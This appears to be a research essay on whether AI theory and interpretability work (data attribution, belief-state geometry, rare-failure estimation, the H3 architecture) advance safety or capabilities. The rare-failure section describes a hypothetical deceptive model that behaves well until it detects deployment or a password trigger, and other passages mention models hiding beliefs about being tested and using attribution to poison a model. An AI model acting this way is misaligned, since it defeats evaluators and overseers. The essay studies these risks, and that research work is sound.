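| Fifth rated least harmful by the classifier | about 47% |

The scores clearly contain information that the classifier missed, but a model that gives harmful answers 40% of the time is still unusable. A developer who knew that all the examples were bad would throw them all away. When Paulo and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of good advice, the classifier worked as well as influence scores at changing the misalignment rate. Attribution is therefore most useful when harmful examples don't look worse than the rest. Scores from other models worked less well, so a developer would probably have to calculate them for each new model.

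In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) got a far larger effect from individual tokens. They left the highest-scoring tokens out of the loss during fine-tuning, which cut emergent misalignment 23-fold in a Llama model and 36-fold in a Qwen model. Leaving out the same number of random tokens made no difference. They scored each token by how much fine-tuning had raised its probability, which takes no gradients, rather than with an influence function. In Llama, the important tokens had more to do with a confident tone than with the subject matter. Paulo and colleagues similarly found that overconfident and plainly wrong advice tended to be more influential, though the relationship was moderate.

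Training text can be related to a behaviour without causing it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, identified internal features that made models behave badly and traced them to web documents, many of them stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. The format of the text evidently mattered as well as its content, and deleting the stories might have done very little to prevent misalignment.

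### Choosing data to save compute

The best-known use of attribution to improve capabilities grew out of work on reliability. Researchers had used datamodels, which predict a model's loss from the choice of training examples, mainly to detect problems such as poisoned data or leaked test questions. In *DsDm*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) used them to choose pretraining data. They used TRAK to estimate how much each of 217 million pieces of web text would help on three target tasks (reading comprehension, trivia and word prediction), then trained on the most helpful pieces.

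A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on this selection matched one trained on randomly selected text with twice the compute in average score across 15 other benchmarks. Accuracy on questions about news articles rose from 7.5% to 15.6%, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, fell from 44.9% to 42.3%. Much of the selected text looked useless to a human reader, and the usual filters for "high-quality" text did no better than random selection.

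#### What selection costs

The twofold saving leaves out the compute used to choose the data. Engstrom and colleagues had to compute a gradient for every candidate text with each of four 125-million-parameter models. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, that is roughly 7 × 10²⁰ operations, more than three times the number needed to train the 1.3-billion-parameter model. On that one run, selection would have used more compute than it saved. Engstrom and colleagues reply, reasonably, that developers train much larger models and can reuse the scores, but larger models also need more text to choose from.

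*MATES* (2024) reduces the computation needed by measuring influence on a small sample and training a separate model to predict it for the rest. It repeats this during training because the most useful data change as the main model learns. Even so, *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that the computation required has limited the practical use of influence functions at scale, and warns that relying on them too heavily could make the data less diverse.

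#### Whether the gain survives at scale

The largest DsDm test used roughly 5,000 times less compute than Kakao's model. Nobody seems to have published a test of influence-based selection near the scale of a leading model, so the best evidence about scale comes from methods that don't use influence. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* tests one called BETR, which picks documents that resemble benchmark questions. Its advantage held from 10¹⁹ to 10²² training operations, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens still scored 1.7 points higher with BETR than with a standard filter. But larger models needed gentler filtering, with the best share of text to keep rising from 3% at 10²⁰ operations to 30% at 10²³.

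With effective compute growing 15x a year, the time-shift formula gives these upper limits. The method in the third row, from *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), selects text based on which neurons the text activates.

| Method | Compared with | Compute needed falls by a factor of | Time gained at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| DsDm (influence) | Random web text | 2 | 3 months |
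| BETR (similarity to benchmarks) | Strong existing filters | 1.8–2.8 | 2.6–4.6 months |
| Neuron activation | Several other methods | 1.27–2.42 | 1–4 months |

The first row probably overstates what influence functions contributed. On one collection of web text, BETR needed 4.7 times less compute than no filtering and 1.8 times less than a simple word-based classifier. The classifier alone therefore reduced compute by a factor of about 2.6, which is more than DsDm saved over random text, though the two started from different collections. A developer who already uses such a classifier might gain little or nothing from influence scores. Matlin and colleagues call for comparing all methods at the same total compute, including the compute used to find the selection rule, and say their case for attribution fails if methods that need less compute perform better.

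These figures also measure benchmark scores, which can rise without the model becoming more capable in general. BETR's large gains came from targeting the benchmarks it was then tested on. When it targeted other benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 65.0%, compared with 64.8% with the classifier. When BETR targeted the tested benchmarks, the resulting model did worse than both of these on a wider set of tasks.

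### Whether the target is all that separates the two uses

In the formula, the two uses differ only in φ. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that developers could use their method to align models during pretraining, just by choosing different targets. The same safety target can also be used to make a model either safer or less safe. Paulo and colleagues trained models on different tenths of the bad advice. Compared with a random tenth, the most influential tenth raised the misalignment rate by about 20 percentage points, and the least influential tenth lowered it by about as much. Matlin and colleagues warn that someone could use a map of harmful data to poison a model.

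In practice, though, a good safety target is much harder to define. A benchmark comes with questions and correct answers, so φ can be the loss on them. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) found that when φ is the loss on examples of a bad trait, it tends to pick out training data about the examples' general topic. Using the model's internal representation of the trait as φ found the relevant data more directly. A researcher could also write a deceptive answer and look for the data that make it more likely, but those may not be the data that would lead a model to deceive on its own.

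The two uses also differ in how much error is acceptable. A company selecting hundreds of billions of training tokens can misjudge many documents and still raise its model's average score. An auditor tracing a rare behaviour may need to find a handful of documents, then show that removing them stops the behaviour. The auditor therefore benefits more from better accuracy on individual examples, while the company benefits more from scoring an entire pretraining collection with less compute.

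A funder can't tell from the method whether a project will help safety or speed up training. Open Philanthropy partly funded DsDm and later, renamed Coefficient Giving, co-funded the bad-advice study with AISI. It would make sense for a safety funder to pay for the parts that benchmark users don't need, such as better ways to define harmful traits as outputs, and retraining experiments that compare attribution with a simple classifier. These experiments can often use a few thousand fine-tuning examples, so they don't require a more efficient way to search a whole pretraining collection. A grant for more efficient search would need a stronger safety case, although turning it down would probably delay companies very little because they can already get similar efficiency gains from simpler filters.

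## Predicting what networks represent and how rarely they fail

Some theorists study the trained model itself, whereas data attribution explains a model's behaviour by its training data. Researchers at Simplex work out what a network's internal activity should look like if it has learned to predict its data well. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tries to estimate how often a network will produce a particular bad output, including outputs too rare to turn up in testing. Neither group has given engineers an obvious way to train models more cheaply. Their work might still help engineers, though, as earlier interpretability research did when H3's developers used ideas from it to design a better language model architecture.

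### What a good predictor should believe

Simplex draws on computational mechanics, a theory developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. The theory describes data as the output of a hidden Markov process, which moves at random between a few states and emits a token with each move. An observer sees the tokens but not the states.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give a simple example. The process emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. It has three states, one for each kind of digit that can come next. An observer who starts watching partway through gives each state a probability of one third, then updates these probabilities with every digit:

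η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾

Here η is the list of current probabilities. T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities that each state emits the token x and moves to each other state. Dividing by the sum makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the observer first sees a 1. The state that always emits a 1 is twice as likely to have produced it as the state that emits a random digit. The observer should therefore assign probability 2/3 to the next digit being random. The table shows the observer's beliefs after a few short strings.

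| Digits seen | Belief that 0 / 1 / random digit is next | Chance that the next digit is 1 | Chance that the digit after it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 33% | 33% |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 50% | 0% |

The observer makes the same prediction for the next digit after "1, 0" as after "0, 1", but has different beliefs in the two cases and needs those beliefs to predict the digit after that. A network that predicts well should therefore keep track of more than its prediction for the next token.

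With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty in one state. The beliefs an observer could reach form a pattern in this triangle, called the belief-state geometry. Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained on such data would contain the same pattern in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing its input.

### The three-state experiment

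They tested this with a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. Its reachable beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that would be hard to produce by accident. They trained a small transformer on the tokens and recorded its residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. This list had 64 entries. They then fitted a linear map from the activations a to the correct beliefs b:

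b ≈ Wa + c

The fractal appeared when they plotted the mapped activations. It emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each was paired with the wrong input, the map sent every point to the middle of the triangle. The fractal therefore came from the network rather than from the fitting.

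In Mess3, beliefs that are far apart also give very different next-token predictions, so the network could have been representing only the predictions. The team therefore tried a process that emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two match. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

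The pattern was spread over several layers and missing from the last one. This fits the theory, because the last layer only has to produce the next token. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), a later collaboration with Simplex researchers, proposes an algorithm that attention could use to carry out a constrained version of the belief update.

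Chan objected that learning mechanics isn't meant to identify what a particular network has learned. Belief-state theory is, and its predictions could easily have failed. But the experiments used networks trained only on data from artificial processes.

### From letter strings towards natural language

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary language models do the same with a process absent from their training data. They gave six open models, with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, strings of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov processes. They designed 30 of the processes, so those are unlikely to have been in the training data. The models' predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters, then levelled off.

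After that point, a linear map could recover the correct beliefs from the activations. At the best layer, its R² was between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. For shuffled or random beliefs, R² was extremely low. The team also overwrote the part of the activations that held the beliefs. Predictions stayed about as accurate when the new values matched the right belief, but got much worse when they matched an unrelated one. The models therefore seem to use these representations.

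Their final predictions were less impressive. The main model, Qwen3.5-9B, was typically about as accurate as a rule that uses only the last three to five letters. For most combinations of model and process, Balcells and colleagues got better predictions by reading them directly from the activations, so the models evidently contained information that they didn't fully use in their final predictions.

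The researchers fitted a new map for every string, using the correct beliefs. This works when a known process generates the letters, but nobody can write down the process behind a novel or a conversation, so nobody can calculate the correct beliefs to look for.

One way round this is to hide a known process in more realistic text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) does this with a variable that has eight states arranged in a ring. A model trained on the text represented the correct beliefs about the state, though more noisily than an ideal observer would. But a control model that had seen the same eight states equally often could also estimate the current state fairly well, since a long passage in one state makes that state obvious. Estimating the state well is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned how the states follow one another.

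*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for belief patterns without planting any. These patterns are hard to identify because several features can fill out a triangle just by each being active in a different kind of context, even if the model doesn't represent how likely each possibility is. Only one group of features passed both a prediction test and a test that altered the model's activations. The paper leaves open whether language models represent hidden variables, such as the type of discourse, in this way.

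For safety, the most useful belief to read might be a model's belief about whether it is being tested. Researchers would need a description of that hidden variable and a way to work out what the model should believe about it. Experiments so far show that it can be possible to read beliefs about hidden variables when researchers already know both. The experiments don't show how to find a belief that nobody has specified, or one that a model has learned to hide.

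### Why sampling misses rare failures

Even if researchers could read a model's beliefs perfectly, the model could still fail on a few inputs. Average-case theory provides little information about these rare failures, which matter most if safety measures have to work every time. The obvious way to estimate how often they happen is to run the model on many random inputs and count the failures.

If a failure has probability p and an evaluator tests N inputs, the typical relative error of the count is about

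1/√(Np)

Estimating a failure probability of one in a billion to within 10% would take about 100 billion tests. An evaluator who runs 65,536 tests has only about a 1 in 15,000 chance of seeing the failure, so they will almost certainly count zero, as they would if the probability were a billion times smaller. From that count, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure happens less than about once in 22,000 inputs.

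*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton of ARC, 2024) suggests that better estimates of these probabilities could help detect deception. A deceptive model might behave well during training and wait for a sign that it has been released before misbehaving. An evaluator could define a distribution of inputs broad enough to include that sign with a tiny probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophe across the distribution.

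### Searching for triggers and extrapolating

Wu and Hilton compared two ways to improve on counting failures. In importance sampling, the evaluator draws inputs that are more likely to cause the failure, then corrects for this by counting each failure as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. Here p(x) is the input's normal probability and q(x) is its probability under the new sampling method.

Suppose the evaluator makes every input that triggers a one-in-a-billion failure a million times more likely. About one test in 1,000 will now fail, so 65,536 tests should give about 66 failures. Counting each as a millionth of a failure and dividing by the number of tests gives the correct estimate of one in a billion. Finding those inputs is the difficult part. One of Wu and Hilton's methods adjusts each position in the text separately. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can find combinations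 of tokens that matter together.

The alternative, activation extrapolation, uses the model's activations on ordinary inputs to estimate how often they would enter the region that produces the bad output, so nobody has to find a failure first. The better of the two versions splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Any first part can then be combined with any second part, so 65,536 real samples give about 4.3 billion artificial ones. If a failure requires two independent conditions that each hold once in 30,000 inputs, the evaluator will probably see each condition a couple of times and can work out that both hold about once in 900 million inputs.

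The team tried these methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. A "failure" meant only that the model chose a particular token as its next word. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times to estimate the true probabilities, and selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could then use only 65,536 runs. For the rarest tokens, the "true" probability is fairly rough because it rests on only about four occurrences.

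They scored the estimates by a measure that depends on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The measure penalizes false reassurance more than false alarm, giving 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high. Both importance sampling methods did better than extrapolation. The version that changes one token at a time did best on the larger models, where tokens interact more. Extrapolation with two independent parts still beat plain sampling, but fitting a bell curve to the scores barely did.

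Many of the raw estimates were zero, which this measure can't handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to other tokens' true probabilities. An auditor of a large model wouldn't know the true probabilities of comparably rare failures. The experiments also used inputs whose tokens were chosen independently. Developers could block a single bad token, but a harmful plan would take many tokens, and perhaps many actions.

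Both approaches did worse in later tests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling often finds no trigger for the rarest outputs and so estimates their probability as zero. Extrapolation tends to overestimate, because parts of an activation can be uncorrelated without being independent. The paper instead breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, if each of nine steps has a one-in-ten chance of following the previous one, the whole series has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening.

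Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation even though importance sampling outperformed it. Importance sampling is essentially a search for bad inputs, which developers already do when they attack their own models and train on what they find. It fails if the search is too hard. For example, a model might misbehave only when its input contains a password, which could be practically impossible to find. An evaluator who understood the mechanism might still be able to calculate how often a random input would contain the password.

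### Estimating outputs without sampling

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) built its research programme around this hope. ARC's *Competing with sampling* starts with a detector that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. Suppose it labels an output catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. All three then hold for one in 10¹⁸ inputs on average. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate that probability from about three million samples instead of 10¹⁸.

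Multiplying the three probabilities works only if the conditions are independent. Suppose a secret trigger makes all three hold together once in a billion inputs. Each condition alone could still look like a one-in-a-million event, but the estimate would be too low by a factor of a billion. ARC therefore wants an explanation of the network's structure that would reveal such connections. The explanation could be as large as the network itself, so ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read it. An algorithm would use it to calculate the probability.

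ARC conjectures that a suitable explanation always exists and makes it possible to do at least as well as sampling in the same running time. It calls this the matching sampling principle. Under a stronger version, developers could find the explanation during training, using about as much compute as the training itself. That could double the compute needed to produce a model, so it would slow capabilities progress unless the explanation also helped with training.

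In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues made the idea work for plain layered networks with random weights and no attention. (Wilson Wu is not the Gabriel Wu of the 2024 paper.) They estimated each network's average output over random inputs.

For a single neuron, this is easy. If its input z follows a standard bell curve and its output is max(0, z), the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this to within 1% by sampling would take about 21,000 samples. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so its input is close to a bell curve. The team's algorithm uses this approximation and then corrects it.

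The corrections are cumulants, numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones describe how neurons vary together, and higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. The algorithm starts with the known distribution of inputs and works out the cumulants one layer at a time, up to some order K. Its average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the width, so for K = 3, doubling the width cuts the error about eightfold. When the team removed two refinements suggested by their error analysis, the error stopped shrinking.

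Wide-network theory usually fixes the input and averages over random weights. Wu and colleagues instead fix the weights and average over inputs, which is more relevant to safety because an auditor has to assess a particular network. They proved that their algorithm is about n times faster than sampling when the depth is fixed and the error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used the more common max(0, z).

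At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they began to do worse than sampling at the highest order tried. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current program spends most of its running time on other steps.

The algorithm did particularly well on rare events. Given the compute needed for 5,695 samples, its typical error was below 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. It beat the alternatives for probabilities down to about one in 57 million.

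#### Distance from real models

These networks were untrained. Training gives the weights the structure that an auditor wants to know about, but that structure breaks the assumption that the weights are random. Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part, and they expect to need a record of training to tell the two apart. Their inputs also followed a known formula, whereas developers know the distribution of real text only through examples.

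The Alignment Research Center (ARC) worked with small language models in 2024 and has since moved towards simpler systems. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton describes the change as a move to theoretical work on random networks. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for those networks. Studying simpler systems is a sensible way to develop a theory, but nobody can yet use this work to estimate how often a released model will do something catastrophic.

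Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, a developer could also train a network to reduce the estimated chance of a rare disaster, even one that never occurred during training. Wu and colleagues tested this kind of training by making a network of width 8 imitate one of width 16. It worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They hope later versions will match or outperform ordinary training, especially when rare events dominate the loss.

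If they succeed, the method could also improve capabilities. The authors mention board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as settings where the inputs and the loss can be defined exactly, and companies want better models for some of these. For now, though, the method contributes almost nothing to capabilities. The work is more clearly safety research than most of the theory above, because it directly targets the rare failures that don't show up in averages. AISI's Alignment Project helped fund it.

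### The H3 architecture as a warning

Explaining a network can also speed up AI, even if the explanation includes no advice on training. The best-known example began with induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated text. In March 2022, Olsson and colleagues argued in Anthropic's interpretability series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that these heads may account for most of a transformer's ability to learn from its prompt. They also had safety in mind, because induction heads form abruptly during training and undesirable abilities might do the same.

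*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, December 2022) used this work to improve state space models. These models carry forward a running summary of the text, whereas attention compares every token with every earlier one. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation for standard attention but only slightly more than doubles it for a state space model. At the time, however, state space models were worse at language than attention-based models.

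To find out why, Fu and colleagues gave small models two tests. In the induction test, a model had to recall which token had followed a special marker earlier in the text. In associative recall, it read a list of letters paired with numbers, then had to give the number for one letter. Two existing state space models did badly on both. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models lacked the ability to remember the token that follows a particular event and to compare tokens across the text.

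They designed the H3 layer to supply both. One part stores the most recent tokens, and another can hold information for the rest of the text. Multiplying their signals lets the layer check whether two tokens match. The researchers then trained models with about 125 million parameters on web text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better.

| Design | Induction test | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
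|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | not reported | not reported | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | not reported | not reported | 19.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer, and the version with two attention layers overtook it. At 1.3 billion parameters, that version also generated text up to 2.4 times faster than a transformer. But this speed comes from the running summary, which other state space models also have. Fu and colleagues didn't report how much training compute H3 would save at equal loss, so there is no good way to convert the gain into months.

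#### Whether the borrowing was necessary

The last two rows of the table suggest that it mattered less than it first appears. H3 was 3 points better than Gated State Spaces when neither had attention, but only 0.2 points better when both had two attention layers. A developer who didn't know about induction heads could have added two attention layers to Gated State Spaces and got nearly the same result.

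Associative recall was an older test, from a 2016 paper on short-term memory in neural networks, and it showed the weakness by itself, though less starkly. H3's multiplications came from earlier work on forms of attention that need less compute. Olsson and colleagues mainly added a reason to think that such simple tests matter for real language. This probably saved Fu and colleagues some time, but others could have found the same weakness without it.

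The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* treats H3 as evidence that publishing interpretability research carries a real risk. It notes that a later architecture, Hyena, built on H3 and also credited research on how transformers work. One commenter said they knew of no advance inspired by interpretability that had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. The discussion dates from early 2024 or before, so it can't rule out an influence on more recent designs.

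#### Knowing what a model lacks

H3 suggests the conjecture that explanations lead to spillover when they show that a model lacks a useful operation, because developers then know what to build. A short test for the operation makes this easier, since engineers can try many designs on it before paying for a large run. Olsson and colleagues described something that transformers could already do, but developers of rival architectures could also use the description as a list of requirements.

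By this reasoning, belief-state research could also help capabilities. If someone proved that an architecture can't track a certain kind of belief, its designers would know what to fix. The finding that models' activations contain better predictions than their answers might already hint at something to fix. An estimate that a model fails once in a billion inputs seems less useful for capabilities, because it measures the problem without identifying a missing operation.

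One commenter on the case study recommended that interpretability researchers focus on models' values, arguing that exploratory work on how transformers compute is more likely to help capabilities. Another replied that ambitious approaches are more likely than targeted ones to help solve problems nobody knew existed. The conjecture somewhat supports the first commenter's view, but it is based mostly on H3 and Hyena. Developers could have gotten most of H3's benefit by adding two ordinary attention layers.

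## What separates results that aid understanding from results that speed up training

The table compares the main cases. The times are upper limits and assume that effective compute grows 15x a year.

| Result | What it predicts | Did theory come first? | Time gained at most | Would developers have managed without it? | Safety use shown so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μP | The best learning rate at any width | Yes | 5 days to 3 weeks | Mostly, by fitting learning rates | Fairer comparisons between model sizes |
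| Chinchilla scaling law | Loss for a given size and amount of text | No | 3 to 6 months | Yes, but perhaps later | Forecasts and compute thresholds |
| Critical batch size | The batch beyond which extra examples add little | Yes | Shorter runs, but no compute saved | Yes, by trial and error | None |
| Muon | The step that lowers the loss fastest under a set limit | Yes, by weeks | 2 weeks to 3 months | Partly, with similar optimizers | None |
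| Edge-of-stability theory | The path of the weights in full-batch training | No | None known | No gain to replace | None |
| Singular learning theory | Which of several solutions training favours | Yes | None known | No gain to replace | Steering very small models |
| Data attribution | How each example affects a chosen output | Partly | About 3 months | Mostly, with simple filters | Modest cuts in bad behaviour in research models |
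| Belief-state geometry | What a model represents about hidden states | Yes | None known | No gain to replace | None on ordinary text |
| Rare-failure estimates | The chance of a rare output | Yes | None known | No gain to replace | Small or untrained networks only |
| Induction heads and H3 | An operation that rival designs lack | No, interpretability did | Not measured | Mostly, by adding attention layers | Some insight into abrupt learning |

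The Chinchilla law produced the largest saving but drew the least on physics-style theory. Theory came first for μP and Muon, but by the more careful estimates each saved three weeks or less. The safety column has few entries, and all of them except forecasts and compute thresholds come from research models. A funder therefore can't rely on what has worked before and needs some other way to guess what to back.

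### Three candidate rules

One possible rule is that results about total loss favour capability. Companies train models to lower the loss, so a theorist who can predict it may also show them how to lower it. All the quantified savings fit this rule, if we include the data-selection method that used the loss on benchmark questions. But people can predict the loss without lowering it, and the edge-of-stability theory and the solvable models of scaling laws have produced no known savings. A funder could use the rule to decide where to look for spillover, but using it to reject work would exclude a lot that is harmless.

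Another rule is that results favour understanding when they concern behaviours that developers don't want or can't see, such as a rare harmful output or a hidden belief about being tested. Extending the rule to all particular behaviours works less well, because customers want many of them. For example, an explanation of how models continue repeated text helped engineers design a new architecture, H3. Wang and Murfet made a small model learn the same behaviour sooner, and Engstrom and colleagues chose training data to improve reading comprehension and trivia. Even the narrower rule has exceptions, because companies can charge more for a reliable model.

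The least useful of the three rules is that results usable without retraining favour understanding. Auditors do need such results, because they have to work with a finished model. But measuring a finished model can make the next model's training cheaper, even though it can't do so for the model being measured. Researchers found induction heads in finished transformers, and Engstrom and colleagues used finished models to score the data for new ones. Results that require training new models can also aid understanding. Wang and Murfet had to train hundreds of small models for their parentheses experiment, which is one of the results closest to a real safety problem.

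A narrower rule fits the whole table. Results speed up training when they concern something that companies already want to improve and suggest a change that engineers can easily try. Neither the edge-of-stability theory nor the belief-state experiments suggest such a change. The fit is weak evidence for the rule, though, because it is easy to write a rule that fits ten cases after looking at them.

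#### Whether low spillover just means immaturity

The rows with no known capability gain may lack one because the methods don't work well enough yet to help anybody. The forum post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* makes this argument about interpretability. It says existing work has contributed to very few capability gains, but suggests that better tools would help safety and capabilities in proportion. One commenter called the research "all one tech tree" and compared it to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for bombs and reactors.

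Some techniques aid understanding without improving performance. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers quoted in the post, observes that techniques for making networks more interpretable often make them perform worse. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, gives a clearer example, interval arithmetic, in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018). A computer stores a lower and an upper bound instead of a single rounded number. For the square root of 2, it might store 1.414 and 1.415. This can't speed up a calculation, and the only reason to do it is to know how large the error could be.

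MIRI contrasts interval arithmetic with probability theory, which can't identify a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI thought a successful theory of alignment could resemble either one, and that researchers would struggle to tell which in advance. The Alignment Research Center's estimates of rare failures look more like interval arithmetic, since they take extra computation and give a developer information about risk. But the center also hopes to train networks with them, so even this work could end up advancing training.

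### Whether the time estimates survive faster growth

The estimates in the table assume that efficiency improves 3x a year, but *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI, gives a range of 3x to 60x. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) stays near the bottom of that range. The estimates it pools include the one for language models by Ho and colleagues, which works out to 2.7x a year, and one for image classifiers, which works out to 2.5x.

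The top of the range comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several capability levels, the author drew a trend line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with the least compute. The compute required fell 16x a year on the median line and 60x a year on a subjectively weighted average. The author forecast a fall of about 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

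The next table repeats the time-shift calculation for faster efficiency growth, with training compute still growing 5x a year.

| Result | Efficiency 3x a year | 10x | 20x | 60x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μP (Kakao's figures) | 5–23 days | 3–16 days | 3–14 days | 2–11 days |
| Muon | 13 days–2.9 months | 9 days–2.0 months | 8 days–1.7 months | 6 days–1.4 months |
| Influence-based data selection | 3.1 months | 2.1 months | 1.8 months | 1.5 months |
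| Chinchilla scaling law | 3.1–6.1 months | 2.1–4.3 months | 1.8–3.6 months | 1.5–2.9 months |
| Doubled scaling exponent (hypothetical) | 3.0 years | 2.1 years | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |

Even at a growth rate of 60x, the estimates shrink by only a little more than half. Because they all shrink by the same proportion, the Chinchilla law is worth at least four times as much as μP at any growth rate. A theory that doubled the scaling exponent would still be worth more than a year, so the worry about theories of exponents still applies.

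The lower growth rates are probably the right ones for leading models. The MIRI estimate measures how quickly developers can catch up with a level someone else has already reached. They can do that partly by training a small model on a larger one's outputs, but a laboratory at the frontier has no larger model to copy. As an example of such copying, Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI mentions DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original BERT model's capabilities using 3% of its training compute.

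Slower growth would weaken these conclusions more. If training compute stopped growing and efficiency still improved 3x a year, a method that halves the compute needed would be worth up to seven and a half months instead of three. Efficiency growth might also slow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the measured gains to changes that help more at larger scales, so developers may have become more efficient largely because they kept building bigger models. If effective compute grew only 2x a year, halving the compute needed would be worth a full year.

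*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes, however, that developers may have found methods that favour large runs because they were scaling up. If their compute were fixed, they might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academics already do to some extent. Theorists also mostly work with small models, so their ideas could then be worth more to companies.

The rows of either table don't add up to a reliable total. Gundlach and colleagues found that a set of changes improved efficiency 7.9-fold together, although their separate effects implied a 21.7-fold improvement. On the logarithmic scale used to calculate the number of months, that is about two-thirds of the expected total.

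### Do theory grants train laboratory staff?

A grant also pays for people, who can take their skills elsewhere. Several well-known theorists have moved to frontier laboratories. Jared Kaplan was a theoretical physicist before he worked on scaling laws and co-founded Anthropic. Greg Yang derived μP at Microsoft and later co-founded xAI, which appears to have used it for Grok-2. Dan Roberts argued that useful theories of deep learning would be sparse, co-wrote a textbook on deep learning theory, and later joined OpenAI.

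These careers show that laboratories want such people, but not that safety grants led to the careers. A list of famous names also leaves out everyone who stayed at a university. Nobody seems to have published a count of where theorists go after a safety grant.

A rough calculation suggests that an ordinary hire matters little. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a figure, based on Epoch AI data, that AI laboratory headcount grows about 140% a year. At that rate, recruiting ten extra theorists would put a laboratory with 1,000 staff about four days ahead of its usual growth. But this treats every hire as average, and one person with Kaplan's influence on scaling laws may matter more than hundreds of typical employees.

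Grants can also draw people towards safety. A University of Melbourne academic commenting on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* pointed out that mathematicians and physicists with the right skills will publish something anyway, and that some of his colleagues already publish many capability papers. He thought persuading them to switch would be an improvement, even though he expected them to choose interesting or prestigious questions, which would often be useful for capabilities too.

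If he is right, whether the effect is good or bad depends on who receives the money. A grant could draw a machine learning researcher away from making image classifiers more accurate, or it could bring in a string theorist who would otherwise never have worked on neural networks. A funder could learn a lot by asking applicants what they would do without the grant, even though they have a reason to give a flattering answer.

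### What secrecy can and can't prevent

In 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless its staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. In most of machine learning, researchers post papers online before peer review. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described the policy as the most extreme reaction it had seen to the dangers of openness.

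Spillover was only part of MIRI's reason for keeping research private. MIRI also thought that its early ideas were too confused to be much use to outsiders, and that explaining them took time away from research. Some of its researchers had noticed themselves avoiding whole areas of thought because an idea there might help capabilities, and they reported thinking more freely in private meetings. This matters for theorists, who often can't tell for five or ten years where an idea will lead. But the evidence that privacy helped is the researchers' own impression of their thinking, and outsiders couldn't check the results.

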